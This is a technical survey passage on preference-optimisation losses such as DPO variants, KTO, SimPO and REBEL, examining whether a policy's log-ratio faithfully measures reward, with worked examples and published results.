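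Labellers often give more than a yes or no. They may mark one response as slightly or significantly better, or rate each response separately. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put this information into DPO's loss:

−log σ( β · s(y_better) − β · s(y_worse) − Δ )

The offset Δ is a constant α times an increasing function of the difference between the two responses' ratings. When α is zero, the loss is the same as DPO's. The justification for the formula starts by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each response's score. The Bradley–Terry probability is the chance that the better response's noisy score is higher, and the new loss uses the chance that it is higher by at least Δ.

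The trained model's score is still β · s(y), and the offset restores only part of the scale. Suppose a target function scores the responses in one pair 0.05 apart and those in another 0.75 apart, and each offset is ten times the difference, so the offsets are 0.5 and 7.5. The loss keeps falling as each gap grows, even beyond its offset. If training stops when both gaps exceed their offsets by 3, the gaps are 3.5 and 10.5, a ratio of 1 to 3, while the true ratio is 1 to 15. Longer training would bring the ratio closer to one.

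Amini and colleagues tested the method by steering GPT2-Large towards positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the known reward. They trained many policies and looked for the ones that no other policy beat on both reward and closeness to the reference model. With 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, all of these were trained with the offset, and with 7,500 pairs 66% were. On a second task, avoiding toxic text, the shares were 100%, 100% and 57% as the data grew from 8,000 to 10,000 pairs. The results suggest that using preference strength helps train a better policy, but they don't measure whether the resulting scores have the right spacing.

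### Fitting the differences directly

If the target function can be queried, there is no need to turn its values into labels. Fisch and colleagues train the policy to match the differences, a method they call reward model distillation:

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · [s(y₁) − s(y₂)] )²

With this loss and β at 0.1, a difference of 0.05 in the target function between two responses requires a log-ratio gap of 0.5, and a difference of 0.75 requires 7.5. The pairs need no preference labels and can come from any source. The loss has its minimum at a finite gap, and multiplying the log-ratio by β converts it to the target function's units. The constant for each prompt is still missing because the loss contains only differences.

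Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy with the lowest possible loss is also the best policy for the penalised objective behind DPO. The theorem assumes that the sampled pairs cover every possible response and that the loss is minimised over all possible policies, but it does not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

Their main experiment does not quite test this ideal case. They treated the scores of a reward model trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries as the true reward, relabelled the data with it, and built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. On each set they trained a new explicit reward model and distilled its scores into a policy. The distilled policies earned a significantly higher true reward than policies trained with DPO or IPO when the longer summary won at most 50% or more than 60% of the time. The advantage disappeared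 on helpfulness data without an artificial bias, where the distilled policy and DPO each won 48.2% of direct comparisons judged by a Gemini model.

In this experiment the policy copied a second reward model that had learned from yes-or-no labels. That model's scores are finite, so the policy has a finite target, but their size still depends on how long the reward model trained and how strongly the developers regularised it. The distillation loss preserves the teacher's scale, so it can restore the scale that the labels lost only if the teacher returns the target function's actual values.

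*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same squared loss in a reinforcement learning algorithm that queries a reward function directly. The paper mentions ROUGE as a possible reward, but its experiments on text used learned reward models. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to every prompt and the reward function scores both. Training then takes the change in each response's log-probability since the round began, and fits the difference between the two changes, divided by a step size η, to the difference in reward. If every round fits exactly and the reward function stays the same, the log-ratio against the starting model is the reward multiplied by the sum of the step sizes, plus the constant for the prompt, so dividing by that sum recovers the reward's units.

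Gao and colleagues also ran a version of DPO that collects data in rounds and queries the same reward model, but keeps only which response scored higher. This comes close to isolating the value of the differences. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones:

| Training method | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 42.7% | 53.7% |
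| DPO in rounds | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% |

The gain of seven or eight points from the second row to the last is good evidence that the size of the differences carries useful information. Part of the gain may come from REBEL's policies moving slightly further from the reference model, with a divergence of 32.6 against 29.7 at the smaller model size. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on the same pairs with each loss. REBEL led by 48.3% to 44.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses scored here with a correction for length, but by only 34.5 to 34.0 on the harder Arena-Hard.

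The theory behind REBEL assumes that the average squared error is small on the kind of responses used in training. This matters for using the policy as a scorer because, as Gao and colleagues write, the error almost certainly won't be small on every individual response. Their bound on the loss in reward includes the square root of the product of the average squared error and a coverage factor. This factor is the largest ratio of a response's probability under some other policy to its probability under the sampling distribution. If that ratio is 100, this part of the bound is ten times as large as it would be if the ratio were 1.

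### KTO: one response and one verdict

Many products collect feedback without comparisons, for example when users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for such data, in which each response has a single label, desirable or undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain gains and losses.

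In that theory, people judge an outcome z by its distance from a reference point z₀. Experiments with monetary gambles led Tversky and Kahneman to this value function:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains, and v(z) = −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

The constants are medians across participants. A gain of 100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of 100 has a value of about −129, so the loss counts more than twice as much. Because the exponent is below 1, each additional unit matters less than the one before.

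KTO keeps the reference point and the flattening on both sides but replaces the powers, which make training unstable, with the logistic function:

v = λ_D · σ(β · [s(y) − z₀]) for a desirable response

v = λ_U · σ(β · [z₀ − s(y)]) for an undesirable response

Training minimises λ_D − v for responses labelled desirable and λ_U − v for those labelled undesirable. The reference point z₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Sampling new responses to measure it would be slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

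With β at 0.1 and z₀ at 5, a desirable response with a log-ratio of 5 has a value of 0.50, one at 15 has 0.73, and one at 25 has 0.88. If training raised the log-ratios of all responses equally, z₀ would rise too and the values would not change. To increase the values of desirable responses, training has to raise their log-ratios relative to the average.

Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's similar-looking factor of 2.25, the weights λ_D and λ_U depend on the label, not on which side of the reference point the response is currently on. In practice they mostly compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15 when there is one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones.

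KTO uses its value function only in the training loss. The function can't be calculated for a new response, because it depends on a label that the new response doesn't have. After training, the score is the log-ratio s(y), or β · s(y) to match the usual definition of the implicit reward. This score is not a measure of human value with loss aversion built in. The value function affects it only indirectly, by determining which examples moved the weights during training and how far.

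In KTO, examples far from the reference point z₀ have little effect on training. With β at 0.1, a desirable response whose log-ratio is 50 below z₀ gets about one thirty-eighth of the weight of one at z₀. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to badly misranked pairs. KTO's weighting keeps it from fitting distant examples that are mislabelled, but it also prevents KTO from learning those that are correct and difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that KTO may underfit for this reason.

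The shape of the KTO loss also makes the score a worse measure of how strongly people agree. Suppose 60% of labellers mark a response as desirable, both weights are 1, and z₀ stays fixed. The average value is then 0.4 + 0.2 · σ(β · [s(y) − z₀]), which keeps rising as s(y) rises. If 99% of labellers approve, it rises in the same way, only faster. KTO therefore pushes up the score of any response with majority approval without limit, even when the labels are noisy, whereas DPO would settle at a gap of 0.41 for a pair that splits labellers 60 to 40. Replacing σ with log σ in the value function would give KTO a finite target too, and so a more informative score, but it can make the model's output worse. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried that change for other reasons, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5% to 42.5%.

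"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" proves that preferences alone do not determine values. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0 and 1, with z₀ = 0 and β = 1. Their values are 0.50 and 0.73. Adding 2 to both rewards changes neither the predicted choice between them nor the best policy, but the values become 0.88 and 0.95. Labels on single responses contain some information about level that pairs lack, since two good responses to one prompt can both be labeled desirable. KTO scores may therefore compare better across prompts, but the log-ratio still depends on what the reference model tends to write for each prompt.

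Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and found that policies trained on them with KTO matched or beat policies trained with DPO, in models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. For Mistral-7B, the win rate against the dataset's own responses was 65% with KTO and 60% with DPO, each with a margin of error of almost four points. They also report that scores, measured from the reference point, tend to be much smaller after KTO than after DPO, and they recommend a learning rate two to ten times higher for KTO. The same score threshold would therefore mean different things for KTO and DPO models.

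### SimPO and the effect of length

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The reference model cancels most of the effect of length, but small changes in the same direction still add up. If preference training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, a 100-token response has a log-ratio of 5 and a 200-token response has 10. If training lowers it by the same amount, the longer response scores lower, at −10 against −5.

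*SimPO*'s loss avoids the sum by using the average log-probability per token, a(y) = log π(y|x) / |y|, where |y| is the number of tokens:

−log σ( β · a(y_better) − β · a(y_worse) − γ )

The remaining score is β · a(y), which does not include a reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the main advantage as ranking responses by the same likelihood the model uses to generate them. The drawback is that responses get a higher score if they were already probable before preference training.

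The margin γ is the same for every pair, unlike the offset of Amini and colleagues, so it stretches the scale without adding information about how strongly one response is preferred. For a pair in which the better response wins 90% of the labels, a margin of 1 moves the best-fitting gap from 2.2 to about 3.1. If the better response always wins, still no finite gap fits best. Because an average log-probability can't rise above zero, the gap can grow without limit only if the worse response's average log-probability keeps falling.

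The right margin depends heavily on the data. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B with this loss on pairs whose scores were close together. The win rate was 3.2% with γ at 6 and 49.5% with γ at 1. On pairs whose scores were far apart, for which they used a larger β, the win rate stayed between 30% and 32%. Their alternative divides the difference between the two averages by the absolute value of their sum, so averages of −0.8 and −1.2 have the same separation, 0.2, as averages of −1.6 and −2.4. Training aims for a fixed separation, which makes the target bounded and removes β, but as with IPO, the target is the same for every pair.

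Averaging the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it can change which response scores higher. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with a mean log-ratio of 0.06 and another has 200 tokens with a mean of 0.05. The sums are 6 and 10, so the longer response has the higher sum but the lower average. Averaging also makes a single mistake matter less in a longer response. A wrong figure that lowers the summed log-ratio by 8 lowers the average by 0.2 in a 40-token answer and by only 0.02 in a 400-token answer.

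Averaging also doesn't make a score immune to padding. If a 100-token response has an average log-probability of −1.0, appending 100 highly predictable tokens that average −0.1 raises the overall average to −0.55. That is a clear improvement under SimPO's formula, although the response has gained only filler. *SimPO* reports that its models perform well without exploiting length. This finding is about text those models wrote, and it doesn't rule out errors when the formula is used to score text from elsewhere.

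Length can also affect the score through the training labels. In the summaries that Fisch and colleagues relabelled, the longer one won 61% of the comparisons in which the lengths differed by at least a tenth. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists length among the shortcuts that policies exploit under both implicit and explicit rewards. A scorer trained on such labels can learn to favour long responses whether it sums or averages. Dividing by length afterwards does not remove this learned preference, and it produces a quantity that DPO and KTO did not fit. A model trained on sums should be scored with sums, and any preference for length is better measured separately, on pairs in which the longer response is known to be worse.

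## Tests in which the target function is known

The direct test of an implicit reward would train a policy on preferences generated by a known function, compute β times the log-ratio for new responses, and compare these scores with the function's values. Several experiments come close, but each leaves out part of this test.

### Judging a policy by what it writes

Rafailov and colleagues ran an early version of such a test in the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews from IMDb and had it continue reviews from their opening words. The target function was a sentiment classifier, and the better continuation in each pair was the one the classifier rated more likely to be positive. They then trained policies with DPO, PPO and other methods, in 22 runs that differed in how far the policy could move from the reference model. Every 100 steps, they measured the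 average reward of the policy's own continuations and its divergence from the reference model.

DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat even PPO policies trained directly on the classifier's output, so its lead must come from better optimisation, not a better estimate of the target.

The test shows that DPO moved probability onto positive reviews, but not that the log-ratios follow the classifier. A policy can come close to the maximum of the penalised objective even when its log-ratios are wrong for some responses. It falls short of the maximum by β times its divergence from the best policy, and the divergence weights each response by how often the policy writes it, so errors on responses it hardly ever writes barely lower the objective. Suppose the best policy gives a response a probability of one in a million, and the trained policy gives it one in a billion.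 With β at 0.1, the response's score is 0.69 too low, but the objective falls by only about one ten-millionth. A scorer often has to rank such responses, because people or other models wrote them.

Two policies can also earn the same average reward but score text differently. In the earlier three-response example, the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards were 0, 1 and 2. The best policy earns an average reward of 1.35. A policy with probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 earns the same, but its log-ratios are −0.51, −1.79 and 1.18, so it scores the worst response above the middle one. Its divergence is also higher, at 0.52 against 0.32, so a plot of reward against divergence could in principle expose the error if the best possible curve were known. Rafailov and colleagues compared training methods only with each other.

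*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) also used the film-review task to compare training losses, including some that GPT-4 had proposed. This test also evaluated the text that the policies wrote.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen et al., 2024) measured how often preference-trained models give the better response in a pair the higher probability. Most models did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. This differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, because a policy can score a pair correctly and still give the worse response the higher probability if the reference model strongly favoured it.

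### Comparing score gaps with ratings

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, examined the scores themselves using UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated by language models. For each held-out pair, they compared the difference in implicit reward with the difference in rating. Because no formula generates the ratings, they exist only for responses in the dataset, and they include the raters' mistakes. But the ratings are numerical, so they can be used to test the spacing of the scores as well as their order.

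Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between the two differences comes to a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on about 60,000 pairs:

| Training loss | Pairwise accuracy | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| DPO with an offset of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
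| DPO with the rating gap as the offset | 71.9% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| DPO with each pair weighted by its rating gap | 72.1% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The Pearson correlation between score gaps and rating gaps is 0.29, so the score gap accounts for only about 9% of the variation in rating gaps. Every pair is ordered with the better response first, which makes all the true gaps positive, so picking the better response does not raise a scorer's correlation. This makes the test harder than it sounds, but the gap between two DPO scores is still a weak predictor of how far apart the ratings are.

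An offset of 1 for every pair makes no difference. Putting the actual rating gap into the loss, much as Amini and colleagues did, raises the correlation only to 0.34.

The last two rows use the paper's own method, which trains on labels saying which of two preferences is stronger. Write m for the implicit reward gap between the better and the worse response in a pair. The loss is

−log σ( m_stronger − m_weaker )

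Training limits the weaker pair's gap to between 0 and 10, holds it fixed, and pushes the stronger pair's gap above it. The iterative version compares every preference with two weaker ones, so each preference takes the stronger role equally often. The random version draws preferences at random, so strong ones take that role more often. Chittepu and colleagues derived the labels from the ratings and then discarded the ratings.

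The iterative version is almost nine points more accurate than the random one, but its Pearson correlation is much lower. According to Chittepu and colleagues, the iterative version gets more of the close pairs right but more of the clear pairs wrong. Accuracy counts mistakes on close and clear pairs equally, so it can rise while the scores match the target less closely. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern. The iterative version has 82% accuracy and a correlation of 0.22, while the random one has 71% and 0.40.

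A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers flipped a growing share of the strength labels, up to half, at which point the labels are random. Both correlations fell, but the iterative version's accuracy rose slightly. Flipping a strength label doesn't change which response in a pair is better, so the iterative version's high accuracy evidently doesn't depend on information about how strong the preferences are.

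The iterative version was the more accurate scorer, but it wrote worse text than the random version. A larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback rated the iterative version's responses above those of plain DPO on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 62.4% for the random version.

Plain DPO's scores followed the ratings much more closely with more preference data. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the Pearson correlation was 0.12 with 5,000 pairs, 0.145 with 7,500, and 0.29 with 60,000. Using the 8-billion-parameter model with 60,000 pairs raised it only to 0.32.

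### Twenty formulas as targets

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) used targets that a short program can compute for any text. They tried to predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce, without running that training, by combining the log-ratios of policies already trained on other rewards. Their experiment therefore indirectly tests what those log-ratios contain.

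The rewards were 20 formulas. One is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, another is the Flesch reading-ease score, and others count paragraphs, code markers or second-person pronouns. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on each formula in two ways. One set of 20 policies used GRPO, an on-policy method in which the policy learns from responses it writes during training. The other set used DPO offline, on fixed pairs of responses written by the reference model and ranked by the formula.

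The method starts from the optimal-policy formula behind DPO. Write s_k(y) for the log-ratio of the policy trained on reward r_k. If a new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, Σ α_k r_k, and every policy is optimal for its own reward with the same β, the best policy for the new reward has the log-ratio

Σ α_k s_k(y) + a constant for the prompt

For example, suppose two rewards each have a weight of 0.5. If one policy makes a response four times as probable as the reference model does and the other leaves its probability unchanged, the combined policy makes it twice as probable, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

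The weights for a new reward come from a regression. The researchers sample several responses to each prompt and compute the new reward and all the log-ratios. They then subtract each prompt's average from both, which removes the unknown constant β log Z(x), and look for the weights that best predict the reward from the log-ratios. To see how well this works, they compute the held-out R² on prompts not used in the fit and call it coverage:

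coverage = 1 − Σ (r̃ − β Σ α_k s̃_k)² / Σ r̃²

The tildes mark values with the prompt's average subtracted. Suppose four responses to a prompt have rewards of −2, −1, 1 and 2 after the subtraction, and the regression predicts −1, −2, 1 and 2. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared rewards to 10, so coverage is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, even though the regression puts two of the responses in the wrong order. If the regression does no better than predicting the average for every response, coverage is zero.

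The experiment also shows how much the missing constant can distort the weights. With 320 prompts and one response each, there was no average to subtract. The resulting weights had a cosine similarity with those from the full data of 0.80 for the DPO policies and only 0.38 for the GRPO policies, where 1 would mean identical proportions. With about 100 prompts and four responses each, subtracting the averages gave similarities of 0.97 for DPO and 0.94 for GRPO.

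### What the combined log-ratios reproduce

Hamidieh and colleagues first tested 32 rewards that were weighted sums of between 2 and 16 of the formulas. For each reward, they trained what they call the target policy directly on the sum and compared it with the combined policy. They measured distance as the divergence between these two policies, divided by the divergence between the target policy and the reference model. A value below 1 means the combined policy is closer to the target policy than the reference model is.

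| Policies combined | Median relative divergence | Closer than the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on-policy with GRPO | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| Trained offline with DPO | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |

These figures use the true weights and correct for the size of the log-ratios. The correction is needed because both training methods discard the reward's scale. A policy trained on a sum therefore moves about as far from the reference model as one trained on a single formula, and the size of a log-ratio here depends more on the training recipe than on the reward.

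With the correction, the combined policies achieved 83% to 100% of the target policies' typical gain in reward, for both GRPO and DPO. The combined DPO policies thus earned about as much reward as the target policies but produced a different distribution of text, as two policies could in the three-response example.

If each DPO log-ratio were its reward divided by β, plus a constant for the prompt, the combined policy should have matched the target policy. The mismatch means that the log-ratios of the original policies, the target policies or both contain something other than the reward. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that offline training is responsible, which is plausible, but the DPO and GRPO runs also differed in other ways. GRPO ran for 28 steps on about 1,500 prompts with a penalty weight of 0.04, while DPO made six passes over 18,000 pairs with β at 0.1. DPO's longer training could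 have widened the gaps further, which would explain part of the result.

The GRPO log-ratios aren't exact copies of their rewards either. The researchers measured how many independent directions the 20 rewards and the 20 log-ratios each vary in, using the effective rank:

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Here p_i is the share of the total variation that lies along direction i. If 20 directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 20. On 2,400 responses from the reference model, the log-ratios had about half the effective rank of the rewards. The measurement puts every reward and log-ratio on the same scale and removes the prompt averages, so log-ratios that copied the rewards exactly would have had the same effective rank.

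Policies trained for different purposes therefore change in overlapping ways. For example, a policy trained to use longer words and one trained to write longer sentences might both drift towards official prose. Each would then reward official prose, even though its own formula doesn't measure that. Hamidieh and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the reference model may have only a few directions that are easy to strengthen.

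They found the same pattern in ten policies trained on ten public reward models. Nine of the policies' log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth's log-ratio, while the nine corresponding reward models explained only 50% of the variation in the tenth's reward. The effective ranks were closer, at 6.1 for the log-ratios and 8.0 for the rewards, when they used the policies' own responses instead of the reference model's, so how faithful a log-ratio appears depends on which model wrote the responses.

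The direct test of the implicit reward would be how well each policy's log-ratio fits the reward that policy was trained on. The paper and its appendices don't report this fit, although the researchers had computed both the log-ratios and the rewards. Coverage can't replace it, because when the target is one of the 20 formulas, the regression leaves out the policy trained on that formula and uses the other 19. If the 20 formulas were completely unrelated and every log-ratio matched its own formula perfectly, coverage would be zero for all of them.

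Coverage measures how much of a new reward is already present in policies trained for other purposes. It exceeded the researchers' chosen threshold of 0.3 for 9 of the 20 formulas in each set. Coverage was always lower for the ten policies trained on reward models, which the researchers split at the median of a modified version of the measure.

| Policies combined | Coverage | Median share of the reward gain | Median relative divergence | Closer than the reference model |
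|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on formulas | high | 0.55 | 0.47 | 9 of 9 |
| GRPO on formulas | low | 0.22 | 1.04 | 5 of 11 |
| DPO on formulas | high | 0.69 | 1.28 | 3 of 9 |
| DPO on formulas | low | 0.29 | 2.01 | 0 of 11 |
| PPO on reward models | high | 0.60 | 0.64 | 4 of 5 |
| PPO on reward models | low | 0.43 | 0.99 | 3 of 5 |

High coverage was associated with a larger share of the reward gain in all three sets. In the DPO set, however, even high-coverage combinations were usually further from the target policy than the reference model was. Log-ratios can therefore fit a reward well on sampled responses and still disagree with it on the text that a policy trained on that reward would write.

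Scaling up the combined log-ratio didn't correct a poor fit. In the GRPO set, multiplying it by 2 instead of 0.5 raised the median share of the reward gain from 0.18 to 0.64 when coverage was high, but the median share reached only 0.26 when coverage was low.

The best predictions came from closely related rewards. The target was an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the combination used policies trained on five smaller reward models from the same family, which were trained on the same preference data. The combined policy matched the target policy's reward gain. On 325 of 347 prompts, it was also closer to the target policy than a policy from a second training run on the large reward model was. This result covers only one target, and a weighted sum of the five smaller models' scores already explained 87% of the variation in the large model's scores.

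### High-value responses missing from the data

Coverage is an average over sampled responses, so it can miss a rare response with a high target value. Suppose the combined log-ratios predict the target perfectly except for one response, whose true reward is 1 higher than predicted. The combined policy produces this response once in a thousand samples. With β at 0.1, the best policy would multiply the response's weight by e^10, about 22,000, and the response would make up 96% of the output. Four samples would miss it 99.6% of the time, leaving coverage at 1. Hamidieh and colleagues give a rare exploit of the reward as an example of such a response.

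Preference data can also lack high-reward responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if a high-reward response can't occur in the training pairs, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves that response's probability unchanged.

In the three-response example, with β at 1 and labellers who compare only A with B, the data don't determine C's score, but gradient descent still gives it a particular value. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, with higher numbers meaning higher probabilities. Starting from the reference model, training lowers A's number and raises B's by the same amount until their scores are 1 apart, and leaves C's number unchanged. The final scores are −0.50 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.00 for C. C is the best response, with a true reward of 2, but it scores below B.

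A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so training on one response changes the probabilities of others. The theorem is therefore better understood as describing the loss, which has no term for the missing response, than as predicting how a real model will behave.

A second result in the paper gives the DPO score a simple meaning in terms of the data. Let π_w be the distribution of the better responses in the pairs and π_l that of the worse ones, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the implicit reward is then

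log [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt

A response that makes up 6% of the better responses and 2% of the worse ones scores log 3, or about 1.1, plus the constant. One that appears in neither group has no defined score, because the ratio is zero divided by zero. The result holds without the Bradley–Terry model, but the independence assumption is unrealistic, since which response counts as better usually depends on what it was compared with.

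Pan and colleagues also tested what happens when good responses are missing. They collected five responses to each prompt and used an explicit reward model with 27 billion parameters to sort them into best, high, medium, low and worst. They then ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model with different combinations and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length. The model started at 12.7%. On UltraFeedback prompts, the results were:

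| Better response in each pair | Worse response in each pair | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Replacing the best responses with low-rated ones lowered performance by 10.7 points. Keeping the best responses and replacing the worst with high-rated ones lowered it by only 2.9. But even the model trained on pairs of low-rated and worst responses doubled its starting win rate, so training carried over to text beyond the pairs. Like the film-review test, this experiment measured what the policies wrote. The reward model had already scored the withheld responses, but Pan and colleagues don't report the implicit rewards the trained policies would have given them.

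## Accuracy on new prompts and rephrased responses

The same language model and preference pairs that give an implicit reward can also be used to train an explicit reward model. The two scorers then share a loss function and differ only in how they compute the score, so testing both on unseen text shows how much accuracy is lost by scoring with probabilities. Unlike the tests with a known target function, these tests rely on labels from people or GPT-4. They measure pairwise accuracy, where random guessing gets 50%.

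### Two scorers trained on the same data

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* measured the implicit reward's lower accuracy on text that was already partly unfamiliar. The training set compares summaries from 47 combinations of sources and the validation set from 241, so many of the validation summaries came from systems whose writing the scorers had seldom or never seen. This difference between the text a scorer was trained on and the text it scores is called a distribution shift.

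Lin and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They trained both kinds of scorer from three models, each time on one of three preference datasets. People labelled the conversations in two of these, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 labelled the third, UltraFeedback. They then tested each scorer on unseen pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They tuned the two methods separately, and as a result trained DPO for two passes over the data and the explicit model for one.

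| Model | Training data | Own dataset, implicit | Own dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
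| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

On their own datasets, the two scorers are about equally accurate, averaging 76.7% for the implicit reward and 76.6% for the explicit one. On the other datasets, the explicit model leads in every row. Across all the shifts they tested, Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward trailed by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. This gap is consistent but small compared with the accuracy both scorers lost on other datasets, which averaged about 10 points for the explicit model and 13 for the implicit reward.

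The results behind the averages also vary by dataset. For Gemma-2B, the explicit model was more accurate on 11 of 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set. The implicit reward was slightly more accurate when the scorer was trained on Arena and tested on Nectar, another chat dataset (68.8% versus 67.8%). After training on HH-RLHF instead, it was much less accurate on Nectar than the explicit model (64.0% versus 68.9%).

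Switching datasets changes the prompts and the responses together, so the researchers also varied each separately with Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had judged. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests.

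A less accurate scorer also produced a weaker model in further training. The policy wrote eight responses to each new prompt, and the responses the scorer rated highest and lowest became a preference pair for the next round of DPO. Gemma-2B started with a length-corrected win rate of 5.88% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, and ordinary DPO raised it to 10.09%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.86% when the explicit reward model chose the pairs, but only to 11.13% with the implicit reward. The experiment covers only one small model, though the gap between the two scorers is large compared with the gains.

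### How training on one pair changes other scores

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the training updates by working out how a single training step on one preference pair changes the score of another response. The two papers share an author, so they are not fully independent.

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that reflects much of the text's meaning. To simplify the formulas, Razin and colleagues hold these representations fixed and train only the last layer. In an explicit reward model this layer outputs the score, and in a policy it is the matrix that turns a representation into probabilities for the next token.

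Suppose the training pair answers prompt x, and we want to know what happens to a response ȳ to another prompt x̄. For the explicit model,

change in score = η · g · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y_better) − h(x, y_worse)⟩

Here h is the hidden representation, η is the learning rate, and g is the weight that the loss gives the training pair, which is larger for misranked pairs. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions. A response's score therefore rises if its representation is more similar to the better response's than to the worse one's. Wording matters only through the representation, so the score of a response can still rise even if it shares no words with the better one.

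For the implicit reward, the formula compares every position k in the new response with every position l in the training responses:

change in score ≈ η · g · β² · [ Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl(y_better) · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ_<k), h(x, y_better,<l)⟩ − the same sum for y_worse ]

The representations are now those of the text before each position. Each inner product is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. With v standing for either training response,

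ρ_kl(v) = 1[ȳ_k = v_l] − π(ȳ_k | x, v_<l) − π(v_l | x̄, ȳ_<k) + Σ_t π(t | x̄, ȳ_<k) · π(t | x, v_<l)

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two terms subtract the probability the model gives each token at the other's position. The final sum, over every token t in the vocabulary, measures how similar the model's predictions are at the two positions. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match, and likely to be negative when they differ but either could plausibly have replaced the other. A sentence and its paraphrase contain many such interchangeable pairs, so raising the score of one can lower the score of the other.

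An example shows the difference. Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, and "Yes" beats "No" in a training pair. Suppose also that the hidden representation is a single number for how strongly the answer expresses agreement, and that the prompt's representation has length 1. The last two columns omit the factors η, g and β², so only the signs and proportions within each column are meaningful.

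| Response | Starting probability | Representation | Change in explicit score | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 1.0 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Sure | 0.2 | 0.9 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| No | 0.2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.3 |

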